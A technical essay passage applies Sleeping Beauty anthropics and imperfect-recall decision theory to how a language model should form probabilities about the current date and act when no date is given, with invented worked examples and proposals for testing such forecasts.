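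Someone who prefers averages must also decide what to average over. *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* considers a Beauty who goes through many rounds of the experiment without knowing which round she is in. If she averages within each round, her best credence in Heads is always one half. If she averages over all the wakings in a possible world, it falls from one half towards one third as the number of rounds grows, exactly as in Bostrom's hybrid. Similarly, a researcher who keeps to 62.5 per cent when there are many language models has to average within each model, and so has to define what counts as one model. It is unclear whether the same weights sold under two names should count once or twice, or whether a minor update creates a new model. Counting runs avoids these questions but still requires a rule for what counts as a run.

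### Whether the weighting is only a convention

Kierland and Monton see no conclusive argument for minimizing either the total or the average of Sleeping Beauty's penalties for inaccuracy, and they consider both goals permissible. Someone who minimizes the total wants her opinions to be as accurate as possible overall, whichever day she holds them, while someone who minimizes the average cares only about the opinion she holds now. The argument for averaging is that she can't tell which waking this is, so her best estimate of its penalty is the average over the wakings it might be.

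That estimate already assumes the halfer's view, because it gives the single Heads waking a weight of one half. A thirder gives each of the three possible wakings one third, so the inaccuracy she expects of her present opinion is $\tfrac13(1-p)^2+\tfrac23p^2$, which is smallest at $p=1/3$. Under a proper scoring rule, anyone with coherent credences expects their own to score best. Caring only about one's present opinion therefore favours averaging only if one is already a halfer.

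Kierland and Monton treat duplicates differently from repeated wakings. If Tails creates a copy of Beauty instead of a second waking, they think she should average the penalties for inaccuracy, since she shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate to improve somebody else's. Which case a language model resembles is hard to say. Its runs can happen at the same time and have no memory of one another, like duplicates, but they all use one set of weights, somewhat as Beauty's wakings all belong to one woman. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, argues that what it is rational to believe shouldn't depend on personal identity. Adding up one's own penalties leads to different beliefs for wakings and for duplicates, so he rejects it and recommends averaging in both cases.

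The principle is attractive for language models because their identity is at least as puzzling as ours. But it only counts against adding up *one's own* penalties. A developer who adds up the penalties of every run with a given context doesn't need a theory of identity either.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, also defends averaging. In his example, a machine scans and destroys Fred's body while he sleeps and recreates him on a moon. If a fair coin lands tails, it also makes a second copy on another moon. Adding up penalties implies that Fred should wake up two-thirds confident of tails, even though he has learned nothing unexpected and could have predicted the change the night before. Schwarz also objects that if scores are penalties, adding them up ranks a single believer with terrible opinions above a crowd of accurate ones. By that standard,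 a model that is never run would score best. This objection would matter if a developer used the total to decide how much to run a model, but it doesn't affect the choice of forecast, since the forecast doesn't change the number of runs.

Schwarz thinks averaging determines how Beauty's beliefs should develop from Sunday, which gives Heads a probability of one half. What her evidence supports when she wakes is a separate question, and he thinks the answer to that is one third. Her knowledge of the set-up supports the four combinations of Heads or Tails with Monday or Tuesday equally, and being awake rules out only Heads with Tuesday. For the invented model, ruling out the months after an early retirement leaves the same sixty combinations of history and month as Elga's two steps, so the short history gets 20 per cent. Training gives a model no earlier belief about the present that would correspond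 to Beauty's on Sunday, so the question about evidence seems more relevant to a run.

However, Schwarz suggests that Fred's evidence may support one half, because after heads there is nobody on the second moon, whereas Beauty exists on Tuesday even if she sleeps through it. When a developer retires a model early, the weights still exist, like the sleeping Beauty, but the later runs never exist, like Fred's missing copy. The argument for one third therefore carries over more easily if we assign the position in time to the weights. But the run is the better choice for the question of the date, so Schwarz's argument about evidence is inconclusive here.

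Some writers reject the assumption that halfers do well on average accuracy. *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* argues in its abstract that halfing is "average accuracy dominated" and that thirding is not. If that is right, the choice between total and average accuracy matters less than Kierland and Monton thought.

The most practical reason to count every run equally is that unequal weights can distort forecasts even from runs that know the date. Suppose a researcher asks every month-6 run of the 100 models how likely the developer is to retire its model at month 12. The developer will retire half of the models then, and those models account for half of the month-6 runs. If the researcher averages the penalties over each model's whole life, a run of a short-lived model counts for $1/12{,}000$ and a run of a long-lived model for $1/48{,}000$, so the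 forecast with the lowest penalty is 80 per cent. This is the Doomsday shift again. Users who plan around that forecast will find that early retirement happens only 50 per cent of the time, which most people would call poor calibration.

Schwarz discusses a similar case in which a coin toss determines whether a person dies soon after waking or lives a long life. Averaging over all her future beliefs would make her confident that she will die soon, which he finds implausible. He therefore averages only over the states that directly follow an earlier one. This restriction doesn't obviously help with a language model, since every run, whether in month 6 or month 40, starts directly from the same frozen weights.

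Another option is to average separately for each context, comparing month-6 runs only with other month-6 runs. The best forecast of early retirement is then 50 per cent, while undated runs still assign the first year a probability of 62.5 per cent. Kierland and Monton accept the corresponding result for Beauty, who keeps a credence of one half after she learns that it is Monday. But this is Bostrom's hybrid, in which a run can predict that its own credence will drop.

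The choice of weighting is partly a choice of goal, and some goals suit the purpose better than others. A developer who wants as few users as possible to receive a badly wrong date should count every run once. Conitzer (2015) notes in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that a thirder's credence in a given result of the coin equals the long-run share of wakings with her information that follow that result. He doesn't think this settles what Beauty should believe, but it does mean that if a run's stated probability follows SIA, it will match the frequency that users as a whole experience.

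### The shape of a good answer

Suppose the invented model's training data ends in December, testing runs from the following April to June at the normal level of traffic, and the public release is on 1 July. The developer retires the model after either 12 or 48 months, with equal probability. The table gives the probability of each calendar year for an undated run. For comparison, the bottom row shows a forecast that puts 60 per cent on the year the data ended, much as the smaller OLMo2 does when asked the year, and spreads the rest evenly.

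| All numbers invented | Cutoff year | 1 year later | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Penalty, counting runs equally | Penalty, averaging within histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0% | 27% | 27% | 18% | 18% | 9% | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| SSA | 0% | 39% | 32% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 1.61 | 1.40 |
| Peak at the cutoff | 60% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 2.53 | 2.53 |

A run that follows the wrong one of the two principles loses only about 0.06, while a run that treats the cutoff year as the present loses about 1 under either principle. In this example, a developer would gain far more by correcting the peak than by settling the philosophical dispute. The dispute would matter more if some histories contained millions of times as many runs as others.

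Both good forecasts assign almost no probability to dates before the cutoff. That probability should still be slightly above zero, because a model may be wrong about when its own data ends, and the log score gives an infinite penalty if the true date was assigned zero probability. The months of testing get about 9 per cent under SIA and 13 per cent under SSA. Most of the probability falls well after release. The median is 21 months after the data ended under SIA and between 14 and 15 months under SSA.

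A real model's service won't necessarily last exactly 12 or 48 months, so the probability the model assigns to later dates should decline gradually instead of falling to zero in the fifth year. The tail can be long, particularly for models whose weights anyone can download. For *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh experimented on models released in 2024 and 2025. Five of the thirteen base models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested had training data ending in September 2020, about five years before the study. Researchers probably account for much of this late use, so the tail should be heavier for contexts that look like experiments than for a request to plan a holiday.

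Once a run reads a date it has good reason to trust, it should move nearly all its probability to that date. If 2 per cent of dated contexts carry a date that a programmer forgot to update, the run should keep about 2 per cent of its probability on later dates. It should give no weight to some stated dates, such as 1 January 1970, which Zahran and colleagues mention as a date that a misconfigured clock can send. A run that reads that date should return to roughly the forecast it would have made without one.

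### Testing a model's forecast

No published study appears to have elicited full probability distributions over the present date from language models and scored them against the actual dates of the runs. The closest is the Stanford work, in which van Adrichem and colleagues found the year at which verb tense switches. They also compared the whole curve of tense probabilities with an ideal one, in which every year before a target year is past and every later year is not. They scored the match by cross-entropy, the average log penalty. When the system prompt named 2041, the version of OLMo2 fine-tuned with a dated prompt scored 0.81, and a version with edited weights scored 0.02. But the researchers chose the target year themselves, and the ideal curve treats it as certain. The measure therefore rewards confidence in a single year, which a run that doesn't know the date should not have.

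A proper test would use a developer's records to draw undated conversations at random from each model's whole period of use, so that busy months supply more of them. The model would give a probability for each month from its cutoff to ten years later, and one for any later date. Researchers would compute the log penalty on the true month and report both the average over all runs and the mean of the per-model averages. It would also help to score simple forecasts, such as the cutoff year, the cutoff plus one year, and a distribution based on how long people used earlier models.

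Old conversations are convenient because a model with frozen weights will make nearly the same forecast today as it would have made on the original date. However, adding a request for probabilities may make the conversation look like a test. Also, strictly speaking, the correct answer would be the date of the test, not the date of the original message. The researchers could avoid this second problem by copying a small random sample of live conversations as they happen and adding the question only to the copies, but they would then have to wait years for the results.

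Researchers can also easily give the model the date by accident. Zahran and colleagues found that many open models come with a chat template, a piece of code that arranges messages into the model's input, which inserts the current date without any notice to the user. If researchers replay a March conversation in November, the template may add a November date. None of the eleven widely used evaluation systems they examined fixes this date by default, and few save the full prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 receives the date from the company's servers even when the system prompt is empty, so outsiders can't test in the ordinary way what it believes when it isn't given a date.

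Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template, where possible, for exams whose answers do not depend on it. The date test needs the same precaution. But if every real conversation with a model included the date, there are no real undated runs whose frequency can be compared with the forecast. The test works best on models that many people use without a date.

Incomplete histories are harder to deal with. If researchers test the forecasts at the end of month 12 for the model that could stay in service for 12 or 48 months, every run so far has taken place in the first year. The forecast with more weight on early dates will therefore score better, even if the model stays in use for three more years. Restricting the test to retired models doesn't solve this, because the recent models among them are the ones that developers retired early. A better test would follow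 a group of models released at about the same time until the last one goes out of use. Nobody has complete records of use for models that anyone can download.

Even excellent records would cover few models. A million conversations with one model provide a great deal of evidence about its traffic but only one example of how long a model stays in use. If one model in a hundred stays in use for a century, a sample of thirty models has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of them, and the results will then favour forecasts with too short a tail. Counting runs equally also lets one very popular model dominate the score. The average score across models is a useful check on that, even for a developer who wants to give as many users as possible the right date.

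## Acting without knowing the date

Suppose the invented model, which has equal chances of being in service for 12 or 48 months, has one undated run a month. In every run, somebody offers it the same bet, which costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the run is in the first year after release. The operator puts up the money and keeps any winnings. Should the model accept the bet in a given run?

Whether a run should accept the bet, counting only its own payoff, depends on the disputed credence. Under SIA, its credence that this is the first year is 40 per cent, so the expected return on its stake of 0.5 is 0.4 and it should refuse. Under SSA, its credence is 62.5 per cent, so the expected return is 0.625 and it should accept.

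| All numbers invented | 12-month history | 48-month history | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that win 0.5 | 12 | 12 | |
| Runs that lose 0.5 | 0 | 36 | |
| Total profit | +6 | −12 | −3 |
| Average profit per run | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.125 |

The expected total is $0.5\times6-0.5\times12=-3$, so an operator who settles every bet should want the runs to refuse. The expected average is $0.5\times0.5-0.5\times0.25=+0.125$, which matters to someone who will settle only one bet, such as an inspector who draws one run at random from the finished archive. It would be strange for the operator to use the average, because a loss in the long history would then count a quarter as much as an equal gain in the short one, though both affect the same account balance equally.

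The two principles disagree only at prices between 0.4 and 0.625. At 0.3 both favour the bet, and at 0.7 both reject it.

### One policy for many runs

Runs with the same weights and context make this choice by the same calculation, so a run in month 3 and a run in month 30 have the same chance of accepting. If the choice of words is partly random, one may accept while the other refuses. In effect, all runs with that context follow a single policy, which the developer sets by training the model.

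Game theorists study such problems as cases of imperfect recall, in which a player lacks information it had earlier. The best-known example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he reaches a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second exit takes him home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. He is absent-minded, and at an exit he can't tell whether he has already passed one.

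If he must plan either always to exit or never to exit, he should never exit, and he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p)+p^2,$$

which is largest at $p=2/3$, where it is $4/3$.

Then he reaches an exit and thinks again. Under his plan he always comes to the first exit and comes to the second two times in three, so he is 60 per cent confident that this is the first. If he now chooses a new $p$ and assumes he will use it from here on, he expects

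$$0.6\,[4p(1-p)+p^2]+0.4\,[4(1-p)+p].$$

This is largest at $p=1/3$, so he now wants to exit twice as often as he had planned. His preferences are the same as in the bar, and he always knew he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny any inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein reply to critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox* (1997) that their target was the standard model of such problems.

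They also mention an older interpretation that suits language models better than a forgetful driver does. The decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests, act at different times, and follow one set of instructions because they can't communicate. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, apply this to AI, noting that users may start the same agent many times in different contexts. In their example, a company puts a recommendation system on many people's phones and can't contact the phones for a day. If every copy makes the same choice, the company learns very little about what people like, so choosing at random helps the copies, as it helps the driver.

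### Which credences suit which decision theory

In his second calculation, the driver gets 60 per cent by counting visits to each exit, as a thirder would, and wrongly combines this with the assumption that his choice now will also be his choice at the other exit. Whether he may assume this depends on decision theory. A causal decision theorist chooses the act with the best effects and treats her choices on other occasions as fixed, while an evidential decision theorist chooses the act that would be the best news, including what it indicates about those other choices.

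Suppose the driver keeps his thirder credences but reasons causally, so he treats his probability of continuing at the other exit as fixed at $2/3$, whatever he does at this one. Exiting now is worth $0.4\times4=1.6$. Continuing now is worth $0.6\times(\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times4)+0.4\times1=1.6$. Since the two options are worth the same, he has no reason to abandon his plan. If he is a halfer who reasons evidentially, he repeats the calculation he made at the bar and gets $p=2/3$ again.

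The repeated bet works the same way. An evidential run that follows SSA assigns each of the two histories a probability of 0.5, but its calculation assumes that if it accepts, all the other runs do too. Its expected payoff is $0.5\times6-0.5\times12=-3$, so it refuses, like the causal run that follows SIA.

| Credences | Decision theory | Highest price worth paying for the bet (invented model) |
|---|---|---|
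| SIA | causal | 0.40 |
| SSA | evidential | 0.40 |
| SSA | causal | 0.625 |
| SIA | evidential | 0.29 |

A run should pay at most 0.40 for the bet if the aim is to maximize the operator's total. The causal run that follows SSA pays too much because it ignores the number of runs in the long history. The evidential run that follows SIA counts those runs twice, once in its credences and once in its payoffs, so at a price of 0.35 it refuses a bet that would earn the operator 1.5 on average.

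Overpaying can guarantee a loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Before release, a bookmaker offers the operator a fair bet that wins 9 if the history is long and loses 9 if it is short. He then offers every run the bet on the first year at 0.5. If the runs reason causally and follow SSA, they all accept. The operator then loses 3 in either history, since the total is $6-9=-3$ in the short one and $-12+9=-3$ in the long one.

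Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book of this kind against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on Tails, and at each waking she pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 on Heads. She loses 5 either way. Other philosophers replied that an evidential halfer would refuse the second bet, as Conitzer (2015) describes in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. In 2010 Rachael Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from Dutch books, provided Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

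The bookmaker must also know no more than Beauty does. If he can check a calendar, he can beat a thirder by selling her a bet on Heads for 15 on Sunday and a bet on Tails for 20 on Monday, each returning 30, and using the calendar to avoid repeating the Monday bet on Tuesday. She loses 5 however the coin lands, but this doesn't show that she is irrational, because he knew the day and she didn't. A language model is often in her position, because nearly everyone who talks to it knows the date. If a user offers a bet on the date to a model that hasn't been told it, the model should treat the offer as some evidence that the bet is a bad one.

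### Contexts that are alike but distinguishable

Briggs's condition rarely holds for a language model. If one user writes "Hello" and another writes "Hi", the two runs have different information, but a model that accepts a bet in one will almost certainly accept it in the other. Conitzer's Dutch book exploits this kind of similarity.

In his version, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour (black if Monday's was white). Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she accepts every bet and Tuesday's room is grey, she makes the second bet once and ends with $42-20-24=-2$. If it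 is not grey, she makes the second bet twice and ends with $66-20-48=-2$.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. There are three equally likely possibilities:

- It is Monday, and tomorrow's room will be grey.
- It is Monday, and tomorrow's room will be black.
- It is Tuesday, and yesterday's room was black.

Halfers and thirders agree on this, which makes the credence in "opposite" two thirds. A causal decision theorist refuses the bet because she expects a return of only $\tfrac23\times33=22$ on a stake of 24. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one, because the two colours play the same role in the problem. Accepting would then gain her 18 over the two days if the coin came up opposite and lose her 24 if it came up grey. The expected value is $\tfrac23\times18-\tfrac13\times24=4$, so she accepts, and is sure to lose 2 overall.

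She mistakenly considers black rooms only in worlds that also contain a white one. The white walls rule out the world in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, so she leaves it out, but accepting the bet in a black room loses money in that world.

She could escape by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. The escape is even harder to defend when two greetings are sent to the same set of weights.

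Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces the two wakings with two women who think alike, sit in separate rooms and share a bank account, and they lose money in the same way. He is less sure that this makes the pair irrational, since groups of rational people sometimes do badly together. But the women want exactly the same thing, as do simultaneous runs of a model working for one operator. So of the two combinations that handled the repeated bet correctly, SIA with causal reasoning is safer for a model whose contexts vary slightly.

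### What winnings can prove about credences

The fact that SIA makes the operator more money doesn't by itself show that it gives the right credences. In another paper, Conitzer warns against such arguments with a game called Three Awakenings, which involves no coin toss. Beauty wakes three times, can't tell the awakenings apart, and presses Left or Right each time.

| Times she presses Right | Payment |
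|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose she reasons causally and is sure that she presses the same button on both of the other occasions. Pressing Right now then adds $100 to her payment in either case, raising it from $200 to $300 if she presses Left on the other two and from $0 to $100 if she presses Right. So she presses Right every time and gets $100, when she could have had $200 by pressing Left every time. Her credences can't explain the loss, since everyone agrees that each day has a probability of one third.

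Conitzer then adds a coin with a 99 per cent chance of heads. After heads the player plays the same game, and after tails she gets $100 for each Left. If she has the odds backwards and is 99 per cent confident of tails, she presses Left every time and earns more than she would with the correct credence, so higher earnings don't show that a credence is right.

The trouble comes from payments that depend on how several choices combine, so Conitzer turns to additive games, in which each choice contributes its own amount to the total and doesn't affect later wakings. He proves that a causal thirder always maximises her expected total in these games, even if her information differs from one waking to another, but a causal halfer may not. Suppose Left pays 3 at a Heads waking and Right pays 2 at each Tails waking. The halfer values Left at $1.5$ and Right at $1$, so she chooses Left, for an expected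 total of 1.5. Always pressing Right would give her an expected total of 2.

The bet on the first year is additive, so the result covers it. But Conitzer doesn't think the result settles what to believe. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she has no reason to maximise a total she cared about on Sunday. Conitzer considers a Beauty who cares only about the chocolate she is about to receive, so that her choices would depend only on her present beliefs. He finds that we learn little more from such restricted cases than from the original puzzle.

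*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) looks for self-locating beliefs that would lead a causal decision theorist to follow the plan that is best in advance. It defines a theory of such beliefs as a rule that doesn't depend on the payoffs. This restriction is sensible because without it, one could always invent a credence to justify the desired act, as with the backwards odds in Conitzer's game.

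Even with suitable credences, a causal reasoner can keep following a bad plan. Tewolde and colleagues show that a causal thirder who reconsiders the best advance plan will always keep it, but will also keep some bad plans. In one of their games, a player who always takes a certain action gets nothing and can't do better by changing that action on a single occasion, but choosing randomly between the other two actions would earn 1.25 on average. They also show that finding the best plan can be computationally very hard, whereas gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, can find plans that satisfy a causal thirder. Developers also train language models with gradient methods, so training on total reward could leave a model with a bad policy that it couldn't improve by changing its action on a single occasion.

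### Choosing a policy without credences

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, does without self-locating credences altogether. At each waking Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. Armstrong asks what price $x$ she would want all her wakings to accept, given the ordinary probability of the coin, what she values, and the fact that identical copies decide alike. If she cares about total profit, the policy is worth

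$$\tfrac12\cdot2(1-x)+\tfrac12(-x)=1-\tfrac32x,$$

and she should pay up to two thirds of a pound, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average profit of her wakings, it is worth $\tfrac12(1-x)+\tfrac12(-x)=\tfrac12-x$, and she should pay up to half a pound, like a halfer.

When Sleeping Beauty can plan on Sunday, before the experiment begins, Armstrong needs only the principle that an agent can commit herself in advance to a later decision. A language model's run has no such earlier moment. For cases like this, he adds the principle that how a problem came about shouldn't affect the decision. A run should therefore act as an earlier self would have wanted, had there been one. A developer choosing how to train the model is in almost the same position as that earlier self.

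The approach also explains why reference classes make so much difference under SSA. The choice of whom to count as a fellow observer, which looked arbitrary, becomes a choice about whom to care about. If Beauty cares about the average welfare of a population that includes many people besides her copies, the most she should pay rises from one half towards two thirds as that population grows. In the same way, the SSA figures for the invented model approached the SIA figures as its reference class included more runs of other models.

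Selfish agents are harder to classify. When the wakings are separate people, an agent who values only her own body pays up to two thirds. If she also counts whichever single copy exists after Heads as herself, she pays up to only one half. Armstrong takes this as a sign that selfishness is not a stable concept. This problem doesn't arise for an operator's runs, because they have no separate money.

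For agents that are similar but not identical, such as runs that see "Hello" and "Hi", Armstrong uses a "self-confirming linking", a restriction on their joint decisions that comes true if both agents believe it. Suppose each copy of Beauty has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding the coupon pretty and valuing it at 5 pence more. The copies can still rely on deciding alike at any price below two thirds of a pound or more than 5 pence above that. Between those prices, believing that they will decide alike wouldn't make it true.

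A policy is little help to a user who asks how likely it is that the model is more than a year past its release. She wants a probability, perhaps for a decision the model knows nothing about. Armstrong's method can supply one if we treat the answer as an act and score it, but we still have to choose how to combine the penalties. Adding them up gives the SIA probability, while averaging them within each history gives the SSA probability.

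Conitzer's result on additive games implies that acting on the SIA probability gives the best total across users, whatever the stakes of each decision. This holds if gains and losses can be summed across users and one user's decision doesn't affect another's. Under those conditions, the model can report a single probability without information about how each user will use it.

### Runs that may be simulations

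Sometimes one run's choice does affect another's. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of developers who test an agent in simulation before they trust it in the real world, where it must act without knowing what it did in the test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) cites both safety testing and privacy as reasons to study imperfect recall, since a medical system may have to delete its data on patients it has rejected as blood donors.

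*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines what happens when agents, including large language models, can simulate each other. Its main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two agents does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the paper's version, the agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the game before they choose.

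A single simulation doesn't help, because agents who have watched one know that they are real and have nothing to lose by defecting. So the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1 per cent, that the device runs no simulation and the agents must act at once. An agent that has watched any given number of simulations therefore has only a 1 per cent chance of being real. Halfers and thirders can agree on this, since agents who have watched exactly that number occur at most once in any history.

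Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen someone defect. The payoffs, invented for this example, are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. An agent that defects gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and also defect, so its real counterpart gets 1. With a 1% chance of being real, the agent's expected payoff is $0.01\times5+0.99\times1=1.04$ for defecting and 3 for cooperating.

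Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is strategically equivalent to repeating the original game with no fixed end. It therefore shares the drawbacks of repeated games, including that one agent can force unfair terms on the other by threatening to defect. They don't claim that actual AI systems will reason this way, only that a rational one would. The example shows how, when a model has no date in its context, uncertainty about its position can change what is best to do, even where the rival principles agree about the credences.

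### Stating a year, giving a range or checking

Most runs will never involve a bet or a simulation device, but many require choosing what year to put in a document. Suppose the version of the invented model whose data ends in December, with testing from April and release in July, is scored on this choice. It loses 10 points for stating a wrong year. If it gives a three-year range, it loses 3 points for vagueness, and 10 more if the true year lies outside the range. Checking a clock or searching the web always gives the right year, but the model loses 1 point for the delay.

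| Expected cost (all numbers invented) | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| State the most likely year | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Give a range, from one to three years after the cutoff year | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Check a clock | 1 | 1 |

Under both principles, the run should check the date if it can and give the range if it can't. The principles would lead to different choices only if checking lost between 4.8 and 5.7 points. The clock needn't be perfect, since one that is wrong 2 per cent of the time raises the loss from checking to only 1.2 points.

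The choice between SIA and SSA can matter more when the run has no clock. Suppose it must decide whether to warn a user that more than a year has passed since the model's release, which has a probability of 60 per cent under SIA and 37.5 per cent under SSA. If a needless warning and a missing one are equally bad, the run should warn under SIA but not under SSA. If a missing warning does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a needless one, it should warn under both. An outdated command that breaks someone's software does much more harm than an unnecessary sentence, so in practice the two principles will usually lead to the same decision here as well.

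Overconfidence leads to larger losses. If checking the clock loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10, a run checks only when it assigns its best guess at least a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A model that assigns a 95 per cent probability to the present being its cutoff year has an expected loss of only half a point if it answers with that year, so it doesn't check. In public use the cutoff year has already passed, and the model loses 10 points every time.
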